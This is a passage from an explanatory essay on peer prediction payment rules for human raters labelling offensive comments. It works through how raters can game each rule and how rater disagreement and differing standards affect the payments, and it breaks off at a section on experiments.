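Honest raters earn 1.33C on average, more than raters who all click "not offensive" every time, but they also spend effort on reading. If C is three cents and the effort of reading is valued at one cent, an honest rater earns an average of four cents and keeps three, while raters who all click "not offensive" without reading keep 3.3 cents.

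Other rules for single items have the same weakness. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that with two raters, two labels and one item, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. In the example, honest raters fail to match on 12 per cent of comments. Suppose they could match every time, with "offensive" still on a tenth of the comments, and so earn more than they do now. Their pay would be 10 per cent of what raters get when all say "offensive" plus 90 per cent of what they get when all say "not offensive", so at least one of those two amounts must be more than honest raters earn now.

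Asking raters for forecasts as well doesn't solve the problem. Under the robust Bayesian Truth Serum of Witkowski and Parkes, raters who all give the same label get the highest possible reward, as Dasgupta and Ghosh point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*.

### Taking R from the reports

A payer with many comments can calculate R from the labels that raters gave to other comments. If everyone labels every comment "offensive", R for "offensive" is 1, and a match pays 1 instead of 10. A match also pays 1 if everyone always says "not offensive". If everyone says "offensive" at random with probability q, the average payment is q²/q + (1 − q)²/(1 − q), which equals 1. Honest raters produce an R of about 0.10 for "offensive" and still earn 1.33 on average.

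Rules of this kind, called multi-task mechanisms, pay raters for giving matching labels more often on the same item than across different items. They all assume that items look alike until someone examines them and that raters can't tell which items the payer will use for which comparison.

Checking each rater's totals against a known base rate doesn't show whether the rater read the comments. If the base rate is one in ten, a rater who flags one comment in ten at random passes the check.

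### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh published the first of these rules in 2013, for two labels. For each comment, the payer does the following:

1. Give the rater one point if her label matches her peer's.
2. Find the share of "offensive" labels, a, among some other comments that she rated, and the share, b, among different comments that her peer rated.
3. Subtract ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is how often two people with those habits would match by chance.

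In the example, honest raters match on 88% of comments and would match on 82% by chance, so each earns 0.06 points per comment. Raters who all say "offensive" every time gain one point and lose one point per comment, so they earn nothing. A rater who always says "not offensive" and is paired with an honest peer also earns nothing, because they match on 90% of comments and the payer subtracts 0.90 points per comment.

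Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. Their proof assumes a rater who makes the effort is right more often than wrong. Shnayder and colleagues show that, with two labels, positive correlation between the raters' signals is enough. The payer doesn't need to know the base rate, but setting the value of a point takes the same rough knowledge as setting C.

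The rule can be expensive. Reading a comment is worth 0.06 points, so a point has to be worth more than 16.7 cents to cover one cent of effort. Scores can be negative, so a payer who can't fine raters has to add a point to every score. Honest raters then average 17.7 cents a comment, compared with four cents under the Peer Truth Serum, because most of the money pays for agreement about harmless comments.

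### The Peer Truth Serum for crowdsourcing

In *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) still pay more for matches on rare labels. They subtract C from the Peer Truth Serum payment, so a match on x pays C × (1/R(x) − 1) and a mismatch costs the rater C. R(x) is now the share of x among all the other reports in the batch.

The payer no longer needs to know the prior, and the raters can have different priors. No payment for labels on a single item worked for Ann and Beth, because their priors differed. Here both would be honest, because each expects R to match her own prior.

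In a small batch, a rare label may not appear among the other reports, and the formula would then divide by zero. A more robust version draws one report from each of n items, including the peer's report on the shared item, and pays nothing for a label that is missing from the sample. This multiplies the expected payment for reporting a label by 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ⁻¹, where R is now the true share of that label among reports. With ten comments, the gain from reading falls from 0.33C to 0.22C, and with 60 it is almost 0.33C again. With two, the expected payments are the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

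Honesty is a strict equilibrium if the payments cover the effort and raters' beliefs are self-predicting, meaning that seeing a label raises a rater's estimate for that label by a larger proportion than her estimate for any other. With more than two labels, small batches also require a margin between the two increases. Suppose seeing an insult triples a rater's estimate for "insult" and doubles her estimate for "threat". The proportional increase for "threat" is then half that for "insult", a ratio of 0.5. If the rarest label has a base rate of 5 per cent, the guarantee holds for ratios up to 0.55 with 30 items but only up to 0.19 with ten, so it covers this example with 30 items but not with ten.

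Under similar conditions, no other joint strategy pays raters more than honest reporting. Radanovic and colleagues give an example with four labels, in which a rater who saw the most common label expects to earn 0.50 by reporting honestly. If the raters agree to merge the labels into two pairs, they match more often, but R also rises, and she expects to earn only 0.33.

They also suggest a way to set C when the payer doesn't know what effort costs. Each rater names the C she would need. The payer picks one value for everybody and sends away the raters who asked for more. Raters can still cheat at this stage if they can share their earnings.

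### More than two labels

Merging closely related labels can help. In the earlier example with threats and insults, a rater who saw an insult could expect to earn more under the Peer Truth Serum by reporting a threat. Estimating R from reports doesn't fix this, because her beliefs are still not self-predicting.

Shnayder and colleagues begin with a table of how much more often each pair of labels occurs on the same item than it would by chance:

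Δ(x, y) = Pr(x and y) − Pr(x) × Pr(y).

For threats and insults, the table is

| | Peer sees threat | Peer sees insult | Peer sees neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater sees threat | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | −0.0350 |
| Rater sees insult | 0.0225 | 0.0450 | −0.0675 |
| Rater sees neither | −0.0350 | −0.0675 | 0.1025 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, extended to three labels, would pay honest raters the sum of the diagonal, 0.16. If the raters called every threat an insult, they would also collect the two off-diagonal entries of 0.0225, for a total of 0.205.

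Shnayder and colleagues propose the general form of correlated agreement, the two-label rule that Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapted to detect copied answers. Their mechanism counts two labels as matching whenever their entry in the table is positive, so "threat" and "insult" match. Raters still gain a point for a match on a shared comment and lose one for a match across different comments.

Honest raters collect every positive entry and no negative one, so they earn 0.205. Raters who behave in any other way collect some selection of the entries, which can't add up to more. Raters who ignore the comments earn zero, because every row and column of the table sums to zero. This proof works for any pattern of beliefs, even one that is not self-predicting. The payer needs to know only the signs in the table, and needs only two raters and three items.

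However, this guarantee still lets raters call every threat an insult without losing any pay, so the payer can't reward them for telling the two apart. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no multi-task rule based only on the signs can give a stronger guarantee. For some patterns, even a payer who knew every probability couldn't design a rule of this type that paid honest raters strictly more than raters who merged or swapped labels.

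To see how common such patterns are, they looked at 325,523 grades students had given one another on 104 questions in online courses, and assumed the grades were honest. Seeing one grade made every other grade less likely on only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none with more. On the rest, Dasgupta and Ghosh's simpler rule would have rewarded merging grades. Correlated agreement could distinguish all the grades, apart from some relabellings, on about half of the questions.

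If the payer doesn't know the signs, a variant estimates them from half of the items and uses them to score the other half. The guarantee is then approximate, and the number of items required grows with the cube of the number of labels.

### A rule for a handful of items

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, removes the need to learn the signs. The payer divides the comments that two raters share into two sets. For each set, the payer counts how often each combination of labels occurs and calculates the determinant of the resulting table. With two labels, this is

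(both "offensive") × (both "not offensive") − (only the rater "offensive") × (only the peer "offensive").

The rater's pay is the product of the two sets' determinants. In the example, the average determinant is proportional to 0.04 × 0.84 − 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.03, so her average pay is proportional to 0.03². If either rater ignores the comments, her average pay is zero. Because the average determinant is squared, two raters with opposite tastes also earn money.

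Kong's rule, Determinant Mutual Information, requires two raters and twice as many items as labels, but no prior knowledge. Honesty maximises a rater's expected pay whatever the others do, and no joint strategy pays more than everyone being honest. The proof assumes that each rater treats all her items the same way. The linear scores of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues don't need this assumption.

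Payments are erratic when a batch has only a few items. For four comments, the formula gives a nonzero result in about one batch out of 180, and the average result is 0.0036. If reading four comments costs a rater four cents, the unit of payment has to exceed 11 dollars to cover it. Larger batches are less erratic, but pay still rises with the square of effort. A rater who reads half the comments and guesses the rest earns a quarter of the full amount, so she has little reason to start reading.

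Kong proves the main result for raters who already have an opinion, such as restaurant customers. If forming an opinion takes effort and no other rater makes that effort, a rater earns zero with any strategy, so their best choice is not to read the item.

### Swapped labels

All four rules pay raters as much for consistently swapping the labels as for honesty. If everyone who sees offence says "not offensive" and everyone who doesn't says "offensive", they agree as often as they would if they were honest. Under the crowdsourcing version of the Peer Truth Serum, R becomes 0.90 for "offensive" and 0.10 for "not offensive", and each rater's average payment is still 0.84/0.90 + 0.04/0.10 = 1.33, before any deduction.

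A payer with no outside knowledge can't fix this. On a second website where 90 per cent of comments really are offensive, honest reports would look exactly like the swapped reports from the first. A rule that sees only reports has to pay the same for identical reports on both websites, so if it pays more for honesty than for swapping on one, it pays more for swapping on the other. Kong and Grant Schoenebeck had earlier proposed a family of rules that pay each rater for the information her reports carry about a peer's, and renaming the labels doesn't change that information.

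Swapping labels doesn't seem a serious danger when there are only two. Raters would have to organise it, read every comment and gain nothing. A payer who knows that most comments are harmless would also notice at once. It seems more likely that a group of raters would misunderstand the task, for example by all reading a five-point scale upside down, and these rules would pay them in full.

### Swear words and other cheap cues

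Raters can also agree by basing their labels on something easy to see. Suppose one comment in ten contains a swear word, and raters flag exactly those comments. They always match, and the share of "offensive" labels is 10 per cent, as the payer expects. The table gives average pay when both raters behave the same way. The amounts are per comment with C at 1 and no deduction, except in the last column, which is for a batch of four comments.

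| Both raters | Peer Truth Serum, R fixed at 0.10 | Peer Truth Serum, R from reports | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label honestly | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Always say "offensive" | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the labels | 8.44 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Flag swear words | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.18 | 0.0324 |

With two labels, correlated agreement gives the same results as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Flagging comments that contain swear words pays more than honest rating under every rule, and scanning for those words takes less effort than reading. Raters could earn the same with an irrelevant cue, such as by flagging the longest tenth of comments or those that begin with a certain letter.

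Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. In their model, raters can either form a careful judgement, which takes effort, or look at a cue, which takes none. If the cue has the same pattern of agreement as careful judgements, any rule that pays on reports alone has to pay the same for both, so every rater is better off using the cue. They state the result for payers who don't know the pattern of honest agreement, but knowing it would not help, because such a cue would match it.

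The theorem shows that such cues can exist, but not that every set of items has one. According to Shnayder and colleagues, a cue is harmless if the positive entries in its Δ table add up to less than those for honest signals, which total 0.06 in the example. A cue that both raters always notice totals 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of comments that have it. It is therefore harmless only if q is below about 3 per cent or above about 97 per cent, and raters can choose a cue between those limits.

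Setting R separately for comments with and without swear words removes this reward, as a classifier's score can, but only for cues the payer has thought of. Radanovic and colleagues advise using batches of items that look very similar, which is easier with photographs of one kind of object than with comments. Kong mentions another approach, developed with Schoenebeck, which assumes more sophisticated raters know what less sophisticated ones believe. That would hold if someone who reads a comment can also tell what a skimmer would say about it.

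### Checks by a trusted evaluator

Gao and colleagues argue that occasional checks work better than comparing raters with one another. With probability p, a trusted evaluator also labels the item, and the payer rewards the rater according to how the two labels compare. Otherwise the rater gets a flat fee. She does best by working carefully, whatever the other raters do, if

p × (expected reward for careful work − expected reward for the best lazy answer) > cost of effort,

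where both rewards are for items that the evaluator checks.

Suppose the evaluator's opinions correlate with a rater's as closely as another honest rater's would, and can't be predicted from swear words. The payer rewards a match with the evaluator under the Peer Truth Serum, with R at 0.10 and C at one dollar. On a checked comment, an honest rater averages 133 cents and a lazy one 100. To cover one cent of effort, the payer has to check just over 3 per cent of comments. Always saying "offensive" earns no extra reward, because the evaluator doesn't always say it too.

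The payer needs more checks after replacing the flat fee with peer prediction. Suppose unchecked comments pay according to the Peer Truth Serum, with R taken from the reports and C set at three cents. Raters who flag swear words then earn six cents on each unchecked comment, while honest raters earn four. For honest raters to come out ahead, the checks have to make up for that two-cent difference and the effort of reading, so the payer has to check about 8.5 per cent of comments.

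Gao and colleagues prove this for any rule under which agreeing on the cue is an equilibrium and pays more than honesty when effort is free and nobody checks. They show that the result covers every rule they knew of that needs no prior knowledge, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues. For rules that also collect forecasts, they assume a symmetric scoring rule.

The comparison favours checks in several ways. It assumes that raters may settle on whichever cue pays best, so peer prediction has to work even in that worst case. If raters never coordinate this way, peer prediction may need no checks at all. The model also assumes that the payer cares only about the number of checks, not the size of the rewards, which suits a teacher handing out marks better than a company paying cash. The evaluator has to be unbiased, and the chance of a check can't depend on what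 raters report.

Dasgupta and Ghosh disagree and call checks very wasteful at the scale required. Much of this disagreement is about how large a reward is acceptable. In the example, p has to be above 30 cents divided by the prize for matching on "offensive". With a prize of ten dollars, the payer checks 3 per cent of comments, which is still 30,000 out of a million. With a prize of 30 cents, the payer has to check them all. A rater would also win the ten dollars only about once in 830 comments, so she would have to trust the payer that careful work pays.

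Checks seem possible even for questions of taste, which have no gold answer, because the calculation above only needs an evaluator who is honest. Kong writes that the lack of a gold answer makes checks impossible, and a defender of peer prediction can also make this objection. The payer could use a small panel of supervised readers drawn from the same public as the raters. If the panel were the website's own staff, raters would learn to predict the staff's taste and stop reporting their own.

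Peer prediction can also increase the effect of a few checks. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if every rater has some chance of an honest, competent peer, never making an effort is no longer an equilibrium. The payer doesn't have to know who these peers are or pay more for matching them. However, the proof assumes that the payer can raise all the rewards as far as necessary. If one peer in a hundred is honest and nobody else reads, a point would have to be worth almost 17 dollars. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues in which a teacher checks one group of students, who then serve as peers for the next group, and so on. Honesty is the only equilibrium, but each student has to know which group she is in.

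### Raters who learn by trial and error

Few raters work out an equilibrium. They are more likely to try things and keep doing what pays. Dasgupta and Ghosh don't model learning, but they prove a relevant result. Suppose raters either read and report honestly or answer at random, in any mixture. As long as some possible peer is honest some of the time, their rule always pays a rater more for reading and reporting honestly more often, if we leave aside the effort of reading.

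The results change when effort has a cost. The following figures are original calculations for the example, assuming a large batch and a reading cost of one cent. They compare honest raters with one other group at a time.

- With R fixed at 0.10, always saying "offensive" pays better than honesty once 3.6 per cent of raters do it, even if reading is free.
- With R from reports, honesty always beats saying "not offensive" every time if C is above 3.3 cents, however many raters do the latter.
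- Against raters who always say "offensive", honesty is sure to win only if C is above 30 cents. At four cents, it loses once about 4 per cent of raters do this, because they make "offensive" a common label and so destroy the prize for it.
- With R from reports and C at four cents, flagging swear words beats honesty once about 6 per cent of raters do it, even if swear words say nothing about who takes offence.

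Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes studied learning with replicator dynamics, a model from biology in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. According to Shnayder and colleagues' summary, honesty was much more stable under rules that pay more for it than for other strategies. But the model assumes that raters can tell from their earnings which strategy is better. Under the Peer Truth Serum, even with honest peers, a rater in the example would have to label about 120 comments honestly and another 120 by always clicking "not offensive" before the difference in average pay reached twice its standard error.

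## Borderline items and raters who differ

So far, we have assumed that each rater either takes offence at a comment or doesn't, and that all raters judge by the same standard. But many real comments are borderline, and what offends one community may be harmless to another. This changes which answers earn the most. It also forces the payer to choose between honest reports, the majority's view and correct labels, which are not always the same.

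### Honest, popular and correct labels

A joke about a footballer's death offends four readers in ten. A rater who is offended and says so is honest but in the minority, and neither "offensive" nor "not offensive" is an incorrect answer.

Another comment uses a code word for an ethnic group. The website's rules ban such words, but most raters don't recognise this one, so they honestly report the wrong label, "not offensive". A rater who also misses the code word, but flags every comment, gives the correct label dishonestly.

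Plain agreement pay steers raters towards the majority's view and the Peer Truth Serum steers them towards honest reports, but neither rewards correctness. A payer who wants correct labels has to hope that the majority of honest opinions is correct. If three raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time, and a larger panel does better. But if most raters miss the same code word, a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong. In *Crowd & Prejudice*, Della Penna and Reid (2012) prove an impossibility result for payers who have no true labels and whose workers share such "prejudices". Raters can also share mistakes about a language model's answers.

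Builders of data sets often treat the majority's view as the correct label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech data sets, counts 48 that use the simple majority label and nine that discard items on which raters disagreed. According to the survey, a single label makes sense when the guidelines set one standard, but is counterproductive when the aim is to record a range of opinions. A payer can also ask raters separately for their own view and for their prediction of other people's. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored AI-generated images both ways for harmfulness.

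### Offensiveness as a matter of degree

When offensiveness comes in degrees, an honest yes or no depends on where the rater draws the line. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe study raters who perceive a number but have to choose between two labels. Their main example is essay grading, but the model fits comments just as well. Rater i's impression of a comment is

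Xᵢ = Z + Zᵢ,

where Z is the part that all raters of the comment perceive and Zᵢ is noise of her own. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The payer announces a threshold, τ, and an honest rater says "offensive" when her impression is above it.

Half of the variation in impressions is noise, so a rater with impression x expects her peer's impression to average x/2. If a comment seems extreme to her, it will probably seem less extreme to her peer.

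### Why a threshold of 0.1 doesn't last

Suppose the payer uses plain agreement pay and announces a threshold of 0.1, so that honest raters flag 47 per cent of comments. On average, raters with impressions above the threshold have a 64 per cent chance that their peer also flags the comment, and raters below it have a 69 per cent chance that their peer also passes it. Both figures are above one half, so honesty is the best reply by the usual two-label test.

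However, these figures are averages over everyone on one side of the line. A rater with an impression of 0.11 should flag the comment, but she expects her peer's impression to be about 0.055, below the threshold of 0.1. She thinks her peer will flag it with probability 0.485, so she earns slightly more by saying "not offensive". The same is true for any rater with an impression between 0.1 and 0.2, because half of that impression is less than 0.1.

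If all raters adjust, the threshold in use becomes 0.2. Flagging then pays only for raters above 0.4, so the threshold doubles again. After five doublings in all, it is 3.2, and raters flag about 1 per cent of comments. A threshold that starts below zero keeps falling until everyone flags everything. Zero is the only finite threshold that raters have no reason to change, but even the slightest error there moves the threshold further and further away.

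In the paper's version, a small share of raters adjusts at each step, so they reach the same outcome more slowly. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe call an equilibrium stable if raters return to it after a small disturbance. They argue that a payer should expect only stable equilibria in practice, because nobody knows the distribution of impressions exactly.

The general condition uses G(x), the probability that a peer's impression is below x when the rater's own impression is exactly x. Under plain agreement pay, a threshold can be an equilibrium only where G is one half, and it is stable only if G is falling there. If impressions follow a single bell curve, G always rises, so no threshold is stable. If impressions form two well-separated clusters, a threshold in the gap between them can be stable, because few raters are near it. Plain agreement pay could therefore work for comments that are nearly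 all either innocuous or vile.

### Rules that settle in the middle

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule deducts chance agreement, so a rater at the threshold does better to flag a comment if her peer is more likely to flag that comment than a randomly chosen one. The threshold therefore holds only if G(τ) = F(τ), where F(τ) is the share of all impressions below τ.

With the same bell curves, zero is again the only threshold that is its own best reply, but it is now stable. The best reply to any threshold is about 0.27 times that threshold, so a threshold of 0.1 shrinks to 0.027 and continues towards zero. The equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer are unstable, as the rule's designers would want. But the payer can't choose the threshold, and raters end up flagging half of all comments. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* shows that raters settle at the same threshold under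 the robust Bayesian Truth Serum and Kong's determinant rule.

The stable threshold depends on how impressions are distributed. If most comments are mild and a few are extreme, the threshold shifts towards the extreme end, and raters would probably flag fewer than half of the comments. If impressions form three well-separated clusters, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has two stable thresholds, one in each gap, so the payer has some choice of threshold.

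### The Peer Truth Serum in the same model

The figures in this part are original calculations that apply the same model to the Peer Truth Serum. Suppose the website wants raters to flag the worst tenth of comments. The threshold is then 1.81, the base rate R is 0.10, and C is 1.

The chance that a peer also flags the comment averages 0.32 for raters above the threshold and 0.075 for raters below it. Because R is between these figures, everyone should be honest under the two-label analysis. But a rater whose impression is exactly 1.81 puts the chance that her peer flags the comment at 0.23. She expects 0.23/0.10 = 2.3 for flagging it and 0.77/0.90 = 0.86 for not flagging it. A rater just below the threshold expects almost the same amounts, so she flags the comment as well.

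Flagging pays better for every rater with an impression above 0.49. If all of these raters flag, the share of flagged comments rises from 10 to 37 per cent, which gives each rater even more reason to expect a flag from her peer. The table shows what happens if all raters switch to their best reply in each round.

| Share of comments flagged | Plain agreement pay | Peer Truth Serum, R fixed at 0.10 | Peer Truth Serum, R updated from reports |
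|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 0.5% | 37% | 37% |
| After two rounds | 0% | 94% | 46% |
| After three rounds | 0% | 100% | 49% |

When the payer updates R after each round, a borderline rater compares her peer's chance of flagging this comment with the current share of flags. She makes the same comparison under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so the only finite resting point is again the median, where raters flag half of all comments. Updating R avoids unanimous flagging, but raters no longer use the chosen threshold.

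The drift under the Peer Truth Serum could be quick. A rater who finds a comment borderline gains 1.44C by flagging it, more than the 1.25C that an honest reader earns on an average comment. With C at three cents, the gain is over four cents per comment.

If R is 0.23 instead, the borderline rater earns the same for either answer, so a threshold of 1.81 is an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If the threshold slips to 1.80, the best reply is about 1.79, and the gap from 1.81 keeps doubling. Comparing raters with a trusted evaluator who always applies the threshold of 1.81 would stop the drift, because the evaluator doesn't adjust to them. But if the evaluator's impressions are as noisy as a peer's, R still has to be 0.23, and a payer who knows only the base rate of 10 per cent can't work out that value.

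All of this assumes that raters respond to small differences in expected pay. Those who take the written guidelines seriously, or who see too few payments to notice a pattern, may keep to the announced threshold much longer.

### Asking for finer labels

Frongillo, Kash and Monroe propose asking for more grades than the payer needs. Raters choose from, say, four grades of offensiveness, and the payer scores the raters by correlated agreement, using a fixed table of which grades count as matching. Afterwards, the payer merges the grades into "offensive" and "not offensive", and can divide them at any of the three thresholds between grades.

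How many grades raters use depends on which grades the table counts as matches. If only identical grades match, raters separate four grades only when the noise in their impressions has at most a quarter of the variance of the shared part. For three grades, the limit is two thirds. With more noise than that, raters merge grades until only a single threshold at zero is left. If neighbouring grades also count as matches, raters keep four grades separate even when their impressions are very noisy. They don't keep three grades separate, because the middle grade then matches every grade and so earns nothing.

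At the example's noise level, the thresholds between the four grades settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The payer can therefore have raters flag roughly 30, 50 or 70 per cent of comments, but cannot have them flag only the worst 10 per cent. A finer scale would give more thresholds to choose from, but there may still be none where the payer wants one.

Grades add another difficulty, because raters may use the same scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) models raters as differing both in how severe they perceive an item to be and in how they turn that perception into a score. For example, some may use only the ends of a scale, while others give mostly scores close to one value. Payment for agreement gives raters a reason to converge, but the payer can't assume that a 3 means the same thing to every rater.

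### How much raters disagree

Borderline cases are common in recent labelling projects. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged whether 1,050 exchanges with language models were harmful. They agreed on 92.6 per cent, but one marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other only 103. These figures imply that both raters marked 93 of the same exchanges, which is only 58 per cent of those the more sensitive rater marked.

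The researchers also report a kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the offensive-comment example, two raters agree on 88 per cent of comments, nearly as often as the raters in the study, but their kappa is only 0.33. Most of the disagreement in the study was about malicious prompts to which the model had given a safe answer, so it may partly reflect uncertainty about what the raters had to judge.

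*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) re-examines HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts published in 2021. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7 per cent of posts in the training portion. In the test portion, 43 per cent of the disputed posts had no "normal" label, so the raters differed only over whether the post was offensive or hateful.

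The raters also highlighted the words that led to their decisions. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was "offensive" or "hate speech", 58 per cent shared more than half of their highlighted words, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Inattentive raters would be unlikely to overlap this much. The overlap is expected if raters see the same thing but set different thresholds for hate speech, as in the model of degrees. Muhumuza and colleagues also recommend a graded scale, but add that three raters per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from ordinary noise.

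Other projects look at who disagrees. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six labels for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. Three labels came from members of the group the post was about and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Outsiders rated posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members did, but posts about Asians as less toxic. The posts were machine-generated, so raters may disagree more or less often about real ones.

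Even so, members and outsiders agreed more often than they would have by chance. About 40 per cent of the posts counted as toxic. If each group had labelled 40 per cent toxic at random, they would have disagreed on 48 per cent.

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts for language models, most of them chosen to be borderline. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. The content of the prompts explained 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Personal traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits.

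### A peer with different standards

Different standards don't automatically give a minority rater a reason to lie. Suppose 80 per cent of a website's raters belong to a majority that finds 5 per cent of comments offensive, and the other 20 per cent belong to a minority that finds 30 per cent offensive. The base rate over all raters is then 10 per cent. When a comment offends a minority rater, she estimates an 8 per cent chance that it offended a majority peer and a 50 per cent chance that it offended another minority rater.

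The table gives what she can expect under the Peer Truth Serum after taking offence, with C at 1 and honest peers.

| Her peer | R for "offensive" | Says "offensive" | Says "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be from the majority | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Known to be from the majority | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| Known to be from the minority | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| Picked at random from all raters | 0.10 | 1.64 | 0.93 |

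In the first row, honesty can cost her money. Seeing offence raises her estimate for a majority peer from 5 to 8 per cent, but the payer's R is 10 per cent, so "not offensive" still pays better. If she always says "not offensive" without reading, she averages 1.06C a comment, compared with 0.99C for honest work.

This happens because R doesn't match the peer's base rate. Setting R to the majority's rate of 5 per cent fixes it. So does picking the peer at random and not telling the rater who it is, because 10 per cent is then the right base rate for that peer. This also works with a much smaller minority, as long as the rater's judgements are positively correlated with those of each community.

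When two communities react in opposite ways, no value of R helps. Members of a group may find a reclaimed slur friendly and object to outsiders' polite condescension, while outsiders object only to the slur. A rater who takes offence then thinks it less likely that a rater from the other group did too. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four raters in two camps, where raters tend to agree within a camp and disagree across camps. If each rater flags half of the items, a rater who takes offence expects her three possible peers to agree with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The average, 0.47, is below the base rate of 0.50, so under the Peer Truth Serum her expected payment is 0.93C for honesty and 1.07C for lying.

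Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule fails here too. Honest raters in this example lose 0.033 points per item on average, and any one of them could gain 0.033 points by reversing all her labels.

### What a payer can't do without knowing the camps

Radanovic and Faltings (2015) prove in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs* that no payment can make honesty strictly best for every rater when raters differ in their judgements and hold different private beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that this result applies when the payer collects only labels and doesn't know how each rater's signals arise.

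If one camp takes offence exactly where the other does not, an offended rater from one camp and an unoffended rater from the other have learned the same thing about the comment, so they expect the same labels from other people. As with Ann and Beth, a payer who can't tell them apart can't make honesty strictly best for both.

Agarwal and colleagues get around this by learning the camps from the labels and accepting a weaker guarantee. Their method extends correlated agreement:

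1. Collect labels from each rater on many items.
2. Sort the raters into a small number of clusters by how they label.
3. For each pair of clusters, estimate a separate table of which labels count as matching.
4. Score each rater against a randomly chosen peer, using the table for their two clusters.

In the example with two camps, an "offensive" label from one camp and a "not offensive" label from the other now count as a match. Honest raters earn 0.23 points per item instead of losing 0.033. The same approach can handle a student who gives only the top and bottom grades, or one who reads the scale in reverse.

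Clustering greatly reduces the data needed. With 100 raters there are 4,950 pairs to learn about separately, but three clusters need only six tables, one for each pair of clusters and one for each cluster with itself. The rule guarantees that any gain over honest reporting, even from a coordinated strategy, is no larger than the errors in the clustering and the estimates. As under the original rule, a rater who ignores the items earns nothing, but she can reverse all her labels without reducing her pay.

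Agarwal and colleagues tested the clustering on eight sets of crowdsourced labels and report that a fairly small number of clusters kept the error small. In one set, 269 people rated how suitable websites were, a task close to content moderation. But every item in these sets had a known true answer, which the researchers used to describe each rater's habits. Opinions about offensiveness have no such answers, so the payer would have to recover the clusters from the labels alone.

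### Pairing raters within a group

A simpler approach is to pair raters only with members of their own community and give each community its own R. In the earlier example, a minority rater would then earn the most by reporting honestly. This also works when communities react in opposite ways, and the payer doesn't have to estimate how they relate to one another.

The payer has to know which community each rater belongs to. More than half of the data sets in *Web(er) of Hate* (78) report no information about their raters' backgrounds. Even when raters' backgrounds are known, they may not predict judgements well. The traits that Li and colleagues measured explained little about raters' judgements, although their prompts covered many kinds of harm and most were not about a particular group. Membership probably matters more for posts about the rater's own group, as in the data that Suvarna and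 colleagues collected. Even then, members of a group don't all share one standard. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes communities' attitudes to reclaimed language as heterogeneous.

Telling raters that their peer shares their background also makes it easier to match that peer's label without reading the item. They can report what people like them are supposed to find offensive, and in a small group they may know one another. The clustering method relies on raters being unable to guess their peer's type. Agarwal and colleagues warn that raters who can guess it may coordinate on a strategy that pays more than honest reporting.

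Muhumuza and colleagues want members of targeted communities to review posts about those communities, but they point out that this work exposes the reviewers to slurs and threats aimed at people like themselves. They ask for, at a minimum, fair pay, clear warnings, mental-health support and the freedom to decline.

With two labels, random pairing and one base rate for all raters therefore seem the better default. Agarwal and colleagues expect judgements to remain positively correlated under most reasonable differences between raters, and the 27.5 per cent disagreement in *ModelCitizens* is consistent with that. The exceptions are likely to be certain kinds of comment, such as those with reclaimed slurs. A payer can look for them by collecting a supervised sample of labels from both communities and checking whether an "offensive" label from one makes the same label from the other less likely.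 The payer could then use within-group pairing only for those comments, where a rater paired with someone from the other community gains nothing by labelling honestly.

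## What experiments with paid raters found

The theory describes raters who work out which report pays best. Researchers have tested peer prediction on real people only a few times, and the results conflict. In several small experiments, paying for agreement made answers more accurate. In a much larger experiment, people on a fixed fee were far more honest than people paid by peer prediction.

### A game in which honesty costs nothing

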